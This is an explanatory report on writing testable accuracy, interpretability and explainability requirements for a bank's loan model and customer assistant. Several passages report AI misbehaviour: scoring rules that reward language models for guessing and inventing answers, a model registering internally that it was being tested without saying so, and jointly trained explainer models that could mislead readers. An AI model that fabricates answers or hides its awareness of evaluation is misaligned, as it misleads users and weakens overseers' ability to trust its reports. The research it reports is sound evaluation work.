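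At these prices, the bank saves money on average by refusing any applicant whose chance of default is above 1 in 11, because at 1 in 11 the expected loss from lending (1/11 × 10,000) equals the expected loss from refusing (10/11 × 1,000). To use this rule, the bank needs a probability for each applicant. Many models already compute one for each case and flag the case when the probability passes a cut-off. The probabilities must also be calibrated, which means that they match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the applicants given a 20% chance of default do default. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave each of the 10,000 applicants a probability of 8% would be calibrated, but it would not distinguish between applicants with higher and lower risk.

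Moving the cut-off changes precision and recall without changing the model. In an example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.3 raises recall from 68% to 96%, but also raises the share of negatives wrongly flagged from 2% to 14%. A developer could therefore report recall at one cut-off and precision at another, so the bank should test the flags at the cut-off it will use.

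The saving of 4.34 million includes only the bank's money, not the losses of applicants who would have repaid but were refused a loan. Such an applicant may lose a car or a house.

### When the output is text

Suppose the bank also wants a language-model assistant to answer customers' questions about their loans. Its answers can be partly right, or it can reply that it doesn't know, and the four counts don't cover either case.

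*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary accuracy scoring encourages models to make things up. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. The researchers asked one model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

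They also examined ten widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and nine gave no credit for withholding an answer. The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Answering "I don't know" can earn some credit there, but the marking instructions suggest that it may earn less than a fair answer containing an invented fact, so guessing may still be the better strategy.

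Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises the expected score under such scoring. How far this explains why real models invent answers is an empirical question, and the paper names other causes, including facts that appear only once in the training text. A buyer does not need to settle that question, because a requirement stated as plain accuracy would in any case favour the supplier whose assistant guesses.

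The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The tester chooses a confidence level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. An assistant that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it is 9. With t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

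Two hypothetical assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 30 unanswered, while the second guesses on all 30 and gets 6 right.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | 52 | 4 |

The assistant that guesses has higher accuracy but does worse on both penalised scores. Measuring accuracy only on the questions an assistant chose to answer would not solve the problem, because an assistant could score 100% by answering one easy question. A supplier should report the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

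Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a wrong answer, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm varies with the use and the users. The bank, however, knows its own use and has already set such a penalty for loans. A repaid loan earns it 1,000 and a default costs it 10,000, so the penalty is 10 times the reward and t is 10/11. The bank should lend only when it is more than 10/11 sure of repayment, which is the 1-in-11 rule expressed as the probability of repayment instead of default.

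The measured accuracy of long answers also depends on whether we count statements or whole answers. Kalai and colleagues treat an answer with any falsehood as an error, but acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural for something like a biography. Suppose each of the assistant's answers contains ten statements, and each statement has an independent 95% chance of being right. The accuracy is then 95% by statement but 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, by whole answer. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the same choice for models that attach several labels to one item. The exact match ratio counts an item as correct only if all its labels are correct, while the Hamming loss counts the individual labels that are wrong. If a single false statement could lead a customer to miss a payment, the bank should count whole answers.

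A language model marks the answers in four of the ten benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may sometimes accept a confident falsehood. A requirement for the assistant should therefore state who or what marks the answers and have a person check a sample of the marks. Standards for this are still being developed. ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, a planned successor to ISO/IEC TS 4213, extends the specification to more kinds of prediction. AI Standards Hub's catalogue page *ISO/IEC CD TR 42106* also lists a separate project on evaluating systems that process language.

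### The finished requirement

For the loan model, the bank can replace the word "accurate" in its draft with this:

> The model shall flag at least 55% of the applicants who default within twelve months of applying (recall). At least 45% of the applicants it flags shall default within that time (precision). The auditor shall measure both on 10,000 applications drawn at random from all personal-loan applications the bank received in 2025, none of which the developer has seen. For each measure, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval shall be at or above the threshold. The auditor shall complete the test by 31 January 2027 and repeat it by 31 January 2028 on applications received in 2026.

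If the 10,000 applicants in the example are the auditor's sample, the model passes. Its recall is 60% (interval 56.6% to 63.4%) and its precision is 51.1% (interval 47.9% to 54.3%).

Approving everyone would fail the requirement because its recall is 0%, and refusing everyone would fail because its precision is 8%. A model that just met both thresholds would catch 440 of 800 defaulters, wrongly refuse about 540 people and save the bank some 3.9 million. If only the bank's costs mattered, precision could fall to 9%, which means refusing ten good payers for every defaulter caught. The bank set the threshold at 45% for the applicants' sake, which was a judgement it could not have derived from a formula.

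The size of the sample matters as much as the thresholds, and for recall the relevant size is the number of defaulters. A sample of 1,000 applicants would include about 80 defaulters, and the interval around a recall of 60% would reach down to 49%. The same model would fail with this sample, so a developer has good reason to ask for a large one.

The requirement covers the model's flags. If officers overrule many of them, the bank's decisions may be better or worse than the flags, and the auditor would have to build a second confusion matrix from the decisions. The test report should contain all four counts so that anyone who prefers another measure can calculate it.

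### How the test can mislead

A model can pass in January and fail later because the applicants have changed. Suppose the economy improves and the share who would default falls from 8% to 4%, while the model still catches 60% of defaulters and flags 5% of good payers. Among 10,000 applicants, it now flags 240 who would default and 480 who would repay. Precision drops to 33%, well below the threshold. Accuracy rises to 93.6%, so a bank that watched only accuracy would think the model had improved, even though approving everyone would now score 96%. The re-test date is meant to catch such changes. A bank that expects a sudden change, such as a new type of customer, should add a re-test for that event, since the model could otherwise wrongly refuse applicants for up to a year.

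Errors in the recorded outcomes, or bad labels, distort the test result even when the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose a clerical error records 1 in 100 good payers as having defaulted. That adds 92 false defaulters to the 800 real ones, and the model rightly leaves all but about 5 of them unflagged. Measured recall falls from 60% to about 54%, so a model that meets the requirement fails the test. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls for testers to report how they established the true outcomes and how reliable these are.

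A real bank has a worse problem, because it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. It could approve a random sample of flagged applicants and wait to see who defaults, but this is expensive. If it approved 100, about 51 would default, and the bank would lose about 460,000 after counting the profit on the other 49. Most banks would rather estimate the missing outcomes. The measured precision then depends partly on those estimates, and the confidence interval doesn't include their uncertainty.

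Leakage occurs when a model has had access to information that it won't have in use, which makes it look better than it is. A loan record might include the number of reminder letters sent, which predicts default very well but doesn't exist when a customer applies. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a less obvious example, a model meant to tell native from non-native speakers of Spanish. If recordings of the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the model can recognise the voice instead of judging the accent. A bank customer with two loans could cause the same problem, so each customer's records should all go in either the training data or the test data. Published benchmark questions can also end up in a language model's training text.

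Repeated attempts at the test are a slower form of leakage. A model whose true recall is exactly 55% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the recall test by luck. If a developer submitted twenty such versions and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Versions tested on the same sample give related results, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. The auditor should keep the sample secret, return only a pass or a fail, and draw a new sample after each failure.

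## Writing and testing an interpretability requirement

To replace "interpretable" in its draft, the bank has to decide who should understand the model from its own structure and what they should be able to do with that understanding. An officer who has to rework a disputed flag by hand needs a simpler model than an analyst who only wants to know which inputs count against an applicant.

### Lipton's three grades

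Suppose the developer can build the loan model as a points scorecard, a decision tree or a neural network. The scorecard looks like this:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | Under 20%: 0 points | 20% to 40%: 2 points | Over 40%: 4 points |
| Time in present job | 5 years or more: 0 points | 1 to under 5 years: 1 point | Under 1 year: 3 points |
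| Missed payments in the past year | None: 0 points | One: 2 points | Two or more: 5 points |

The system adds up the points and flags anyone with 7 or more. An applicant who spends 45% of their income on debts, started their job eight months ago and has missed no payments gets 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 points and a flag. Four months later, if nothing else had changed, the same person would get 5 points and no flag.

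A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point (a leaf) marked "flag" or "no flag". A neural network passes the inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum.

In the workshop version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes three levels of understanding how a model works: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

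A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. An officer can do this with the scorecard in about a minute. A neural network with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons needs 12,100 multiplications for one applicant. At ten seconds each, they would take an officer about 34 hours.

The decision tree falls in between, because its size can grow much faster than the work needed for one case. A tree ten questions deep can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. The officer can trace any applicant's path in ten steps but could hardly keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. The bank should specify in its requirement which kind it wants.

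Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The rule "Under one year in the job: 3 points" has such an explanation, as does each question in a decision tree. The neural network's inputs may be familiar, but the weights between its hidden layers have no obvious meaning.

Even on a scorecard, the meaning of a weight depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs the weight on vaccination also reflects their higher risk. An officer who reads "3 points" as the effect of changing jobs could make the same mistake.

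Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the scorecard does, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even when the training data is new. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This grade of transparency matters to a bank that retrains its model every year and wants to know that the procedure will work reliably, but it doesn't help an officer who is dealing with an applicant.

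A model's type doesn't determine which grades it has. According to Lipton, linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because any of them can grow too large to follow. A scorecard with 2,000 rows could be harder to work through than a network with four neurons. Lipton adds that people have none of the three grades, so a bank that replaces an officer's intuition with a scorecard, even a mediocre one, improves on all three.

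*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the grades as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, however, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If the supplier replaced the card's three rows with "factor A", "factor B" and "factor C", each computed by another program, an officer could still add up the points without knowing what the factors meant.

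The third grade, algorithmic transparency, has also changed meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, still uses Lipton's three names but defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A supplier who discloses every weight of a neural network might meet that definition but not Lipton's. A contract that names a grade should therefore also define it.

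### Intrinsic interpretability and two kinds of black box

In the March 2025 final draft of their technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC define intrinsic interpretability as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". They add in a note that people must be able to understand this information as well as access it, and that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

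The draft also distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A closed box gives outsiders only its outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. A one-page formula locked in a safe is closed to applicants but not opaque. Publishing a large neural network's weights means it is no longer closed, but it is still opaque. A "no black boxes" clause could forbid either kind, so the bank should write "closed" or "opaque" instead and define the term.

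A requirement that uses the word "intelligible" still has to say intelligible to whom and how to test it. The draft's definition of simulatability comes closer to a test, because it refers to people who apply the model's criteria "mentally to obtain the output". Read strictly, "mentally" would rule out pencil and paper, which the officer will surely use. The bank can take the idea from the draft and write its own conditions. If it wants to cite the definitions, it should cite the published specification, whose wording may differ.

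### Counting parts or testing people

The easiest test of interpretability is to count something, such as the inputs in a formula, the rules in a list or the leaves of a tree. An auditor can do this in minutes and get the same answer every time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses such a proxy when it limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The alternative is to give people the model and test what they can do with it.

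Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | Who and what | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, real task | Loan officers decide real applications with the scorecard, and the auditor checks whether they decide better |
| Human-grounded | People, simplified task | Officers or members of the public work out the flag for sample applications |
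| Functionally grounded | No people, a proxy | The auditor counts the rows on the card |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure the outcome the bank cares about. They are also slow and expensive. A bank may wait a year for results because loan defaults take time to appear.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list several tasks for human-grounded tests. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and must predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what would have to change to produce a different one. For example, an officer might have to work out that the applicant with 7 points would not be flagged if they cut debt payments to 40% of income. A third task asks people to choose the better of two explanations, which shows what they prefer but not what they have understood.

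Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies suitable once tests with people have shown that the count tracks understanding. Without such tests, a count can mislead because different kinds of model have different parts. The numbers alone don't show whether a formula with six inputs is easier to follow than a model that compares each applicant with six typical customers. Even within one kind of model, six familiar inputs may be easier to understand than three obscure ones.

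A supplier's evidence should match its claim. The fact that the card has nine entries supports a claim about its size, but the supplier needs results from officers to claim that they can use it.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that forward simulation can be measured in several ways and that there is no agreed protocol. Its survey asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and scored the share of correct answers. To capture decomposability, it asked how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves within a range. The equivalent question for the scorecard would be whether an applicant's points can rise as their time in the job increases. An officer who can add but has never looked at the card as a whole might get the output question right and the decomposability question wrong.

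### What readable models did for people guessing flat prices

Older experiments show why the choice of task matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula, and the researchers varied only how they presented it. Participants saw a version with either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Within each version, some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. The rounded predictions were the same in all four groups for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

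The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a fifth group that had no model. For each flat, participants with a model guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The researchers measured simulation error as the distance between the guess and the model's prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-input model had the smallest error by a clear margin (p < 0.001).

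That success did not carry over to their decisions. On ordinary flats, people would have done better to follow the model, because its estimates were more accurate than their own. But those who saw the small, readable model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model as a black box (p = 0.5).

The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model valued it at $700,000 more than a one-bathroom flat of the same size, which was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003), although seeing the weights might have been expected to help them notice the problem.

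A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and the readable versions no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments, displaying the weights had distracted people from the odd flat, and that people who had just predicted the model's high price then stuck to it.

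The fourth experiment tested the distraction explanation on another 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who saw the black box. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This fits the distraction explanation well, although a warning would probably help whatever the cause.

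In a later analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights was the worst of the four at predicting the model's output. The screen showed everything they needed, but they would have had to multiply and add eight numbers to use it. People may not work out a formula's result even when they can see the whole formula and each input has a plain meaning.

The experiments used lay people, one kind of model and a task with nothing at stake, so trained loan officers might behave differently. Still, the results show that people who can predict a model do not necessarily notice when it is wrong. If the bank wants officers to catch the model's mistakes, it has to test for that separately. It could also mark unusual applications and have officers form a view before they see the flag, since both changes seemed to help in the experiments.

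### The finished requirement

The bank decides that its officers should be able to rework any flag by hand, so that they can check a disputed result without the developer. It replaces "interpretable" with this:

> The model shall be a points scorecard printed on one side of one sheet. On all 10,000 applications in the accuracy test, the points on the sheet shall produce exactly the same flags as the system. A loan officer with one hour's instruction, the sheet, the application and a pencil shall work out the applicant's points and flag within three minutes, and both shall match the system's in at least 95% of cases. By 31 January 2027 the auditor shall test this on 40 officers, drawn at random from those who handle personal loans. Each officer shall work through ten different applications, five drawn at random from those the system flagged and five from those it did not. The lower end of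 the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases that match, adjusted for repeated answers by the same officer, shall be at least 95%.

The second sentence prevents a supplier from running a neural network in the system and printing a scorecard that only imitates it. Officers would then reproduce the scorecard's result perfectly, but the test would show nothing about the model that makes the decisions. The scorecard may be useful as a post hoc explanation, but it does not make the network interpretable.

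Flags are rare, so an officer who wrote "no flag" every time would match the model in 90.6% of randomly drawn cases, much as approving everyone was 92.0% accurate. If the test uses five flagged and five unflagged applications, that officer scores 50%. Asking for the points as well as the flag catches officers whose total is wrong but still on the correct side of 7.

The bank might be tempted to save money by testing only 40 applications. Suppose officers get 38 of them right, which is exactly 95%. That doesn't establish that they would get 95% right in general. The usual way to calculate a range for the true rate from a small sample is the Wilson interval,

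(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 40, it runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives 88.2% to 101.8%, and its impossible upper end shows why it is unsuitable here. Officers who match the model only 85% of the time would still get 38 or more of 40 right about once in 20 attempts.

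Even a perfect score on 40 applications would not bring the lower end of the Wilson interval up to 95%. When every answer is right, the lower end is n / (n + z²), which is 91.2% for 40 applications and first reaches 95% at 73. A test with 73 applications would allow no mistakes, so officers who are right 98% of the time would fail it more than three times in four. With 400 applications, the pass mark is 389 correct answers, and the same officers would pass about nine times in ten.

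These figures assume that all answers are independent, but an officer who misreads one row of the card will repeat the mistake. If answers by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, ten answers from each of 40 officers provide about as much information as 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 211, independent answers, and the pass mark rises from 389 to 392. Ten officers with 40 applications each would provide much less information, so the requirement specifies many officers with a few applications each.

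A pass shows that officers can simulate the model. They might still not know why a short time in the job loses an applicant 3 points, and the flat-price experiments give no reason to expect that they would overrule the flags that are wrong. To test whether they would, the bank could add a second requirement, in which officers decide old applications with known outcomes, including some unusual ones, and the auditor compares their decisions with and without the card.

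### Interpretability as a field of research

In recent years, "interpretability" has also come to mean a research activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained neural network, usually one that nobody can read, and try to work out how it produces its outputs. The developer of a large language model may have an interpretability team because the model is not interpretable in the bank's sense. A supplier that advertises "interpretability research" is therefore not necessarily offering a model that an officer can follow.

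The researchers hope to improve decomposability above all. They look for parts of a network whose function they can describe, such as a neuron that becomes active when a text is about a particular subject, and then trace how the parts work together. For years the main obstacle was that many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts in the first, and studied the second model instead.

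Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) and argues that older tools and network designs made neurons look more tangled than they are. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons (counting positive and negative activity separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely.

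Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds, large networks would come much closer to decomposability than Lipton expected, but no closer to simulatability. In a network with a million neurons, nobody would understand 2% to 4% of them, or 20,000 to 40,000 neurons, and no officer could work through the rest by hand.

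Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly make AI safer. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months.

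Lindsey is more optimistic about translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for production models on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One reason for using them is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

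*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate an activation, the list of numbers that represents a network's internal state at some point in its work, into words. One language model describes the activation, and a second tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt numbers match, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

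Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally registered that it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers checked such findings by other methods. These checks matter because training rewards a good reconstruction but does not explicitly reward a description for being faithful or even readable. Two models trained together could therefore, in principle, settle on wording that rebuilds the numbers but misleads a human reader.

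Such a translation is a post hoc explanation by this report's definitions, even though an interpretability team produced it. It can help people audit a large language model, for which no scorecard exists, but it would not let an officer rework a flag from the loan model.

### Does the word name anything?

Lipton concluded from the variety of definitions that interpretability is not one concept, and that anyone making a claim about it should first define it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a short formula, captures it. Krishnan says people who ask for interpretability usually want something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. They can often get that without interpreting the algorithm, and insisting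 on interpretation narrows the choice of solutions.

The bank could apply this advice. If it fears that the model treats women unfairly, it can check whether the model wrongly flags a larger share of good payers among women than among men. The overall share is 5%. This comparison measures what the bank is worried about, and it works equally well on a scorecard and an opaque network. A readable scorecard with no row for sex might still produce unequal results, because time in the present job may differ between the sexes.

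The flat-price experiments support the first half of the objection. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a hidden property that researchers can study only through its effects, such as how well users predict a model's output or detect its errors. If interpretability were a single property, increasing it should improve all of these effects. But showing people the small model's weights made them better at predicting its output and worse at correcting its errors.

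A requirement can avoid this objection because it does not need the word "interpretable". The bank's finished text never uses it, and its test would give the same result if the term were abandoned. The word is imprecise, but some of the things people have used it to express can be stated precisely.

Some researchers partly agree with the second half of the objection, that interpretability is merely a means. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on machine learning in medicine, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines decide well together. On that view, a hospital should ask which purpose an opaque model threatens before demanding an interpretable one. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that some systems, such as those that sort letters by postal code, need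 no interpretation because errors do little harm or long use has shown that the system works.

They see a need for interpretability where people cannot state everything they want from a system. The bank can test for unequal treatment of women because it has thought of that danger. It cannot test for a danger nobody has thought of, but someone reading the scorecard may discover one. For example, the card gives 3 points to anyone who changed jobs in the past year, including a surgeon who moved to a better-paid post. A reader can see this at once, but an auditor with only the flags would have to think of testing such an applicant.

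Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from their model's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, so they invented a flat with three of them to test participants. The participants had the same weights on the screen but mostly missed the problem. A readable model therefore seems to benefit people who have the time and skill to look for faults in it. At the bank, that means the developer and the auditor more than the officer with a queue of applicants.

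## Writing and testing an explainability requirement

A refused applicant never sees the scorecard and mostly wants to know why the bank refused them. The word "explainable" in the bank's draft should get them an answer. An explainability requirement can also cover models that no officer could work through by hand. Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with the neural network, which has 20 inputs, including income and postcode, and flags the same 940 of the 10,000 applicants. Nobody can understand the network by reading it, so a person or a tool has to explain it.

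### A relation with five places

Whether a system is explainable depends on what is being explained, to whom and in what context. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) aims to clarify what people mean when they demand explainability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates its definition in a common notation: a system is explainable if some means M can produce, in a context C, an explanation of a thing X with respect to an aspect Y for a target group G. Information counts as an explanation only if it makes any representative member of G understand X in that respect.

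Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. They define a system as explainable if an explainer can give information that enables an addressee to understand an aspect of the system in a particular context. They found that earlier definitions differ mainly in how they specify these elements. The aspect, for example, might be the whole system, the model's internals, a decision, the system's performance or the information it has about the user.

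The bank has to fill the places separately for each audience.

| Place | For a refused applicant | For the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| System | The loan system, including the officer | The neural network |
| Aspect | Why it refused this application | Which inputs drive the flags in general |
| Audience | Adults with no training in statistics | Someone who can run the model and read statistics |
| Context | A letter read at home, with nobody to ask | A two-week audit with access to the model and the test data |
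| Explainer | The program that writes the letters | The developer's analysts and their software |

The same information may need a different form for each audience. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives the example of a navigation system that leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on. The log of traffic messages explains the detour to an engineer because it records an accident ahead, but a driver needs a symbol on the map.

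The explainer does not have to be part of the system, since a manual written by an engineer can also explain it. Leue and colleagues therefore distinguish the system that explains from the system being explained. For example, a smart-home app can explain why a coffee machine did not carry out someone's order. If one firm supplies the bank's network and another supplies the letter program, the contract has to specify which firm is responsible when the reason in a letter is wrong.

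The bank can't assume suppliers will fill the places in the same way. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a review of 105 studies, found a definition of explainability, explicit or implicit, in only 56 of them.

The definitions also set different standards of success. An explanation must make people understand according to Köhl and colleagues, enable them to understand according to Chazette and colleagues, and contribute to their understanding according to Leue and colleagues. Almost any letter would meet the last standard. The first is much stricter, especially when it applies to any representative member of the audience, but then much depends on who counts as representative. Bohlender and Köhl introduced this condition so that a map could still count as an explanation if one driver couldn't read maps. In a contract, a supplier could use it to dismiss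 every applicant who failed to understand the letter as unrepresentative. Testing the letter on a random sample of applicants, with a required pass rate, also tolerates a few failures but doesn't let the supplier choose which ones to exclude.

A test also needs some observable sign of understanding. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating understanding as a set of human abilities. The auditor could check, for example, whether an applicant can say what would have changed the result. Asking whether the letter was clear is a weaker test, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Success at a task can also be misleading. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer can apply a ready-made fix for a bug without understanding the bug. Similarly, an applicant told that another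 4,000 of income would have been enough may know what to do but not why.

### Rationale and justification

ISO/IEC's 2025 specification defines explainability by whether a given audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. ISO/IEC 22989, the general AI vocabulary from 2022, defines it as the property of an AI system to express important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. A system that prints "income, debts, postcode" under each flagged application could meet the 2022 definition, because it lists factors in words anyone can read. To apply the 2025 definition, the auditor has to find out whether the chosen audience can tell from the list why the system flagged the application.

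The newer definition is stricter about the audience, but it may allow explanations that don't reflect how the system made its decision, because "reasons" can mean two things. In the March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC define a rationale as the information on which the system actually based its decision, and a justification as information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it.

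Suppose an applicant has a low income and lives in a postcode where many past borrowers defaulted. The network flags the application because of the postcode, and would have flagged it at any income. The refusal letter says that the applicant's income is too low. The bank's lending rules allow officers to refuse a loan on that ground, so the letter gives a valid justification. It doesn't give the rationale, and if the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the result will be another refusal.

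The draft accepts both as reasons and defines an explanation as a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. The letter about income therefore counts as an explanation under the draft, and a supplier could argue that a system producing such letters is explainable. If the bank wants the real reasons, it should ask for the rationale and define that term.

In the draft, an interpretation is what a person understands, with or without an explanation. After reading the letter, the applicant believes that their income led to the refusal. A neighbour who has compared notes with others on the street may suspect the postcode, and that interpretation is better even though the bank has given the neighbour no explanation.

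### How post hoc methods look for reasons

With an opaque network, the rationale has to come from a post hoc analysis of the trained model. Leue and colleagues use "post hoc" differently, for any explanation given after the event it concerns. By their definition, a refusal letter would be post hoc even if it listed the applicant's points on a scorecard.

Post hoc explanations can be local, about a single prediction, or global, about how the model generally works. Zhong also sorts explanations by the question they answer, such as why the model gave a result, how to get a different one, or what the overall pattern is. Feature attribution, counterfactuals and surrogates each suit one of these questions.

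Feature attribution splits an output into contributions from each input. Suppose the network flags any applicant whose estimated chance of default is at least 20%, and it estimates a 24% chance for one applicant. Only this applicant's income and postcode are unusual. An analyst replaces those two entries with typical values and reruns the network.

| Income | Postcode | Estimated chance of default |
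|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 8% |
| Applicant's own | Typical | 10% |
| Typical | Applicant's own | 14% |
| Applicant's own | Applicant's own | 24% |

The two entries together add 16 percentage points, but their shares depend on the order in which the analyst puts them in. If income goes in first, it adds 2 points and the postcode then adds 14. If the postcode goes in first, it adds 6 and income adds 10. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over all possible orders:

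Income: (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 points

Postcode: (6 + 14) / 2 = 10 points

Twenty inputs can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so programs such as SHAP, which apply this idea, usually estimate the average. The program that writes the letters may then have to translate the result, because the network's inputs can differ from what the applicant entered. For example, the form might ask for the date a job began, while the network receives the number of months in the job divided by the applicant's age.

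Two sound attribution methods can give different results because they measure different things. Suppose that either the income or the postcode alone would be enough to flag another applicant. A method that measures the effect of removing one entry at a time gives both a score of zero, because the flag stays each time. The Shapley method divides the whole effect among the entries and assigns half to each.

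In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that widely used explanation methods often disagree in practice, and that practitioners often resolve the disagreement with ad hoc rules. A requirement that specifies only "a recognised attribution method" therefore lets the supplier try several and keep the most convenient result.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The analyst decides which entries may change, has a program search for a small change that removes the flag, and reports the result. For the applicant with the 24% chance, the program might find that an income of 31,000 instead of 27,000 would have lowered the estimate to 19%. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it again with the higher income.

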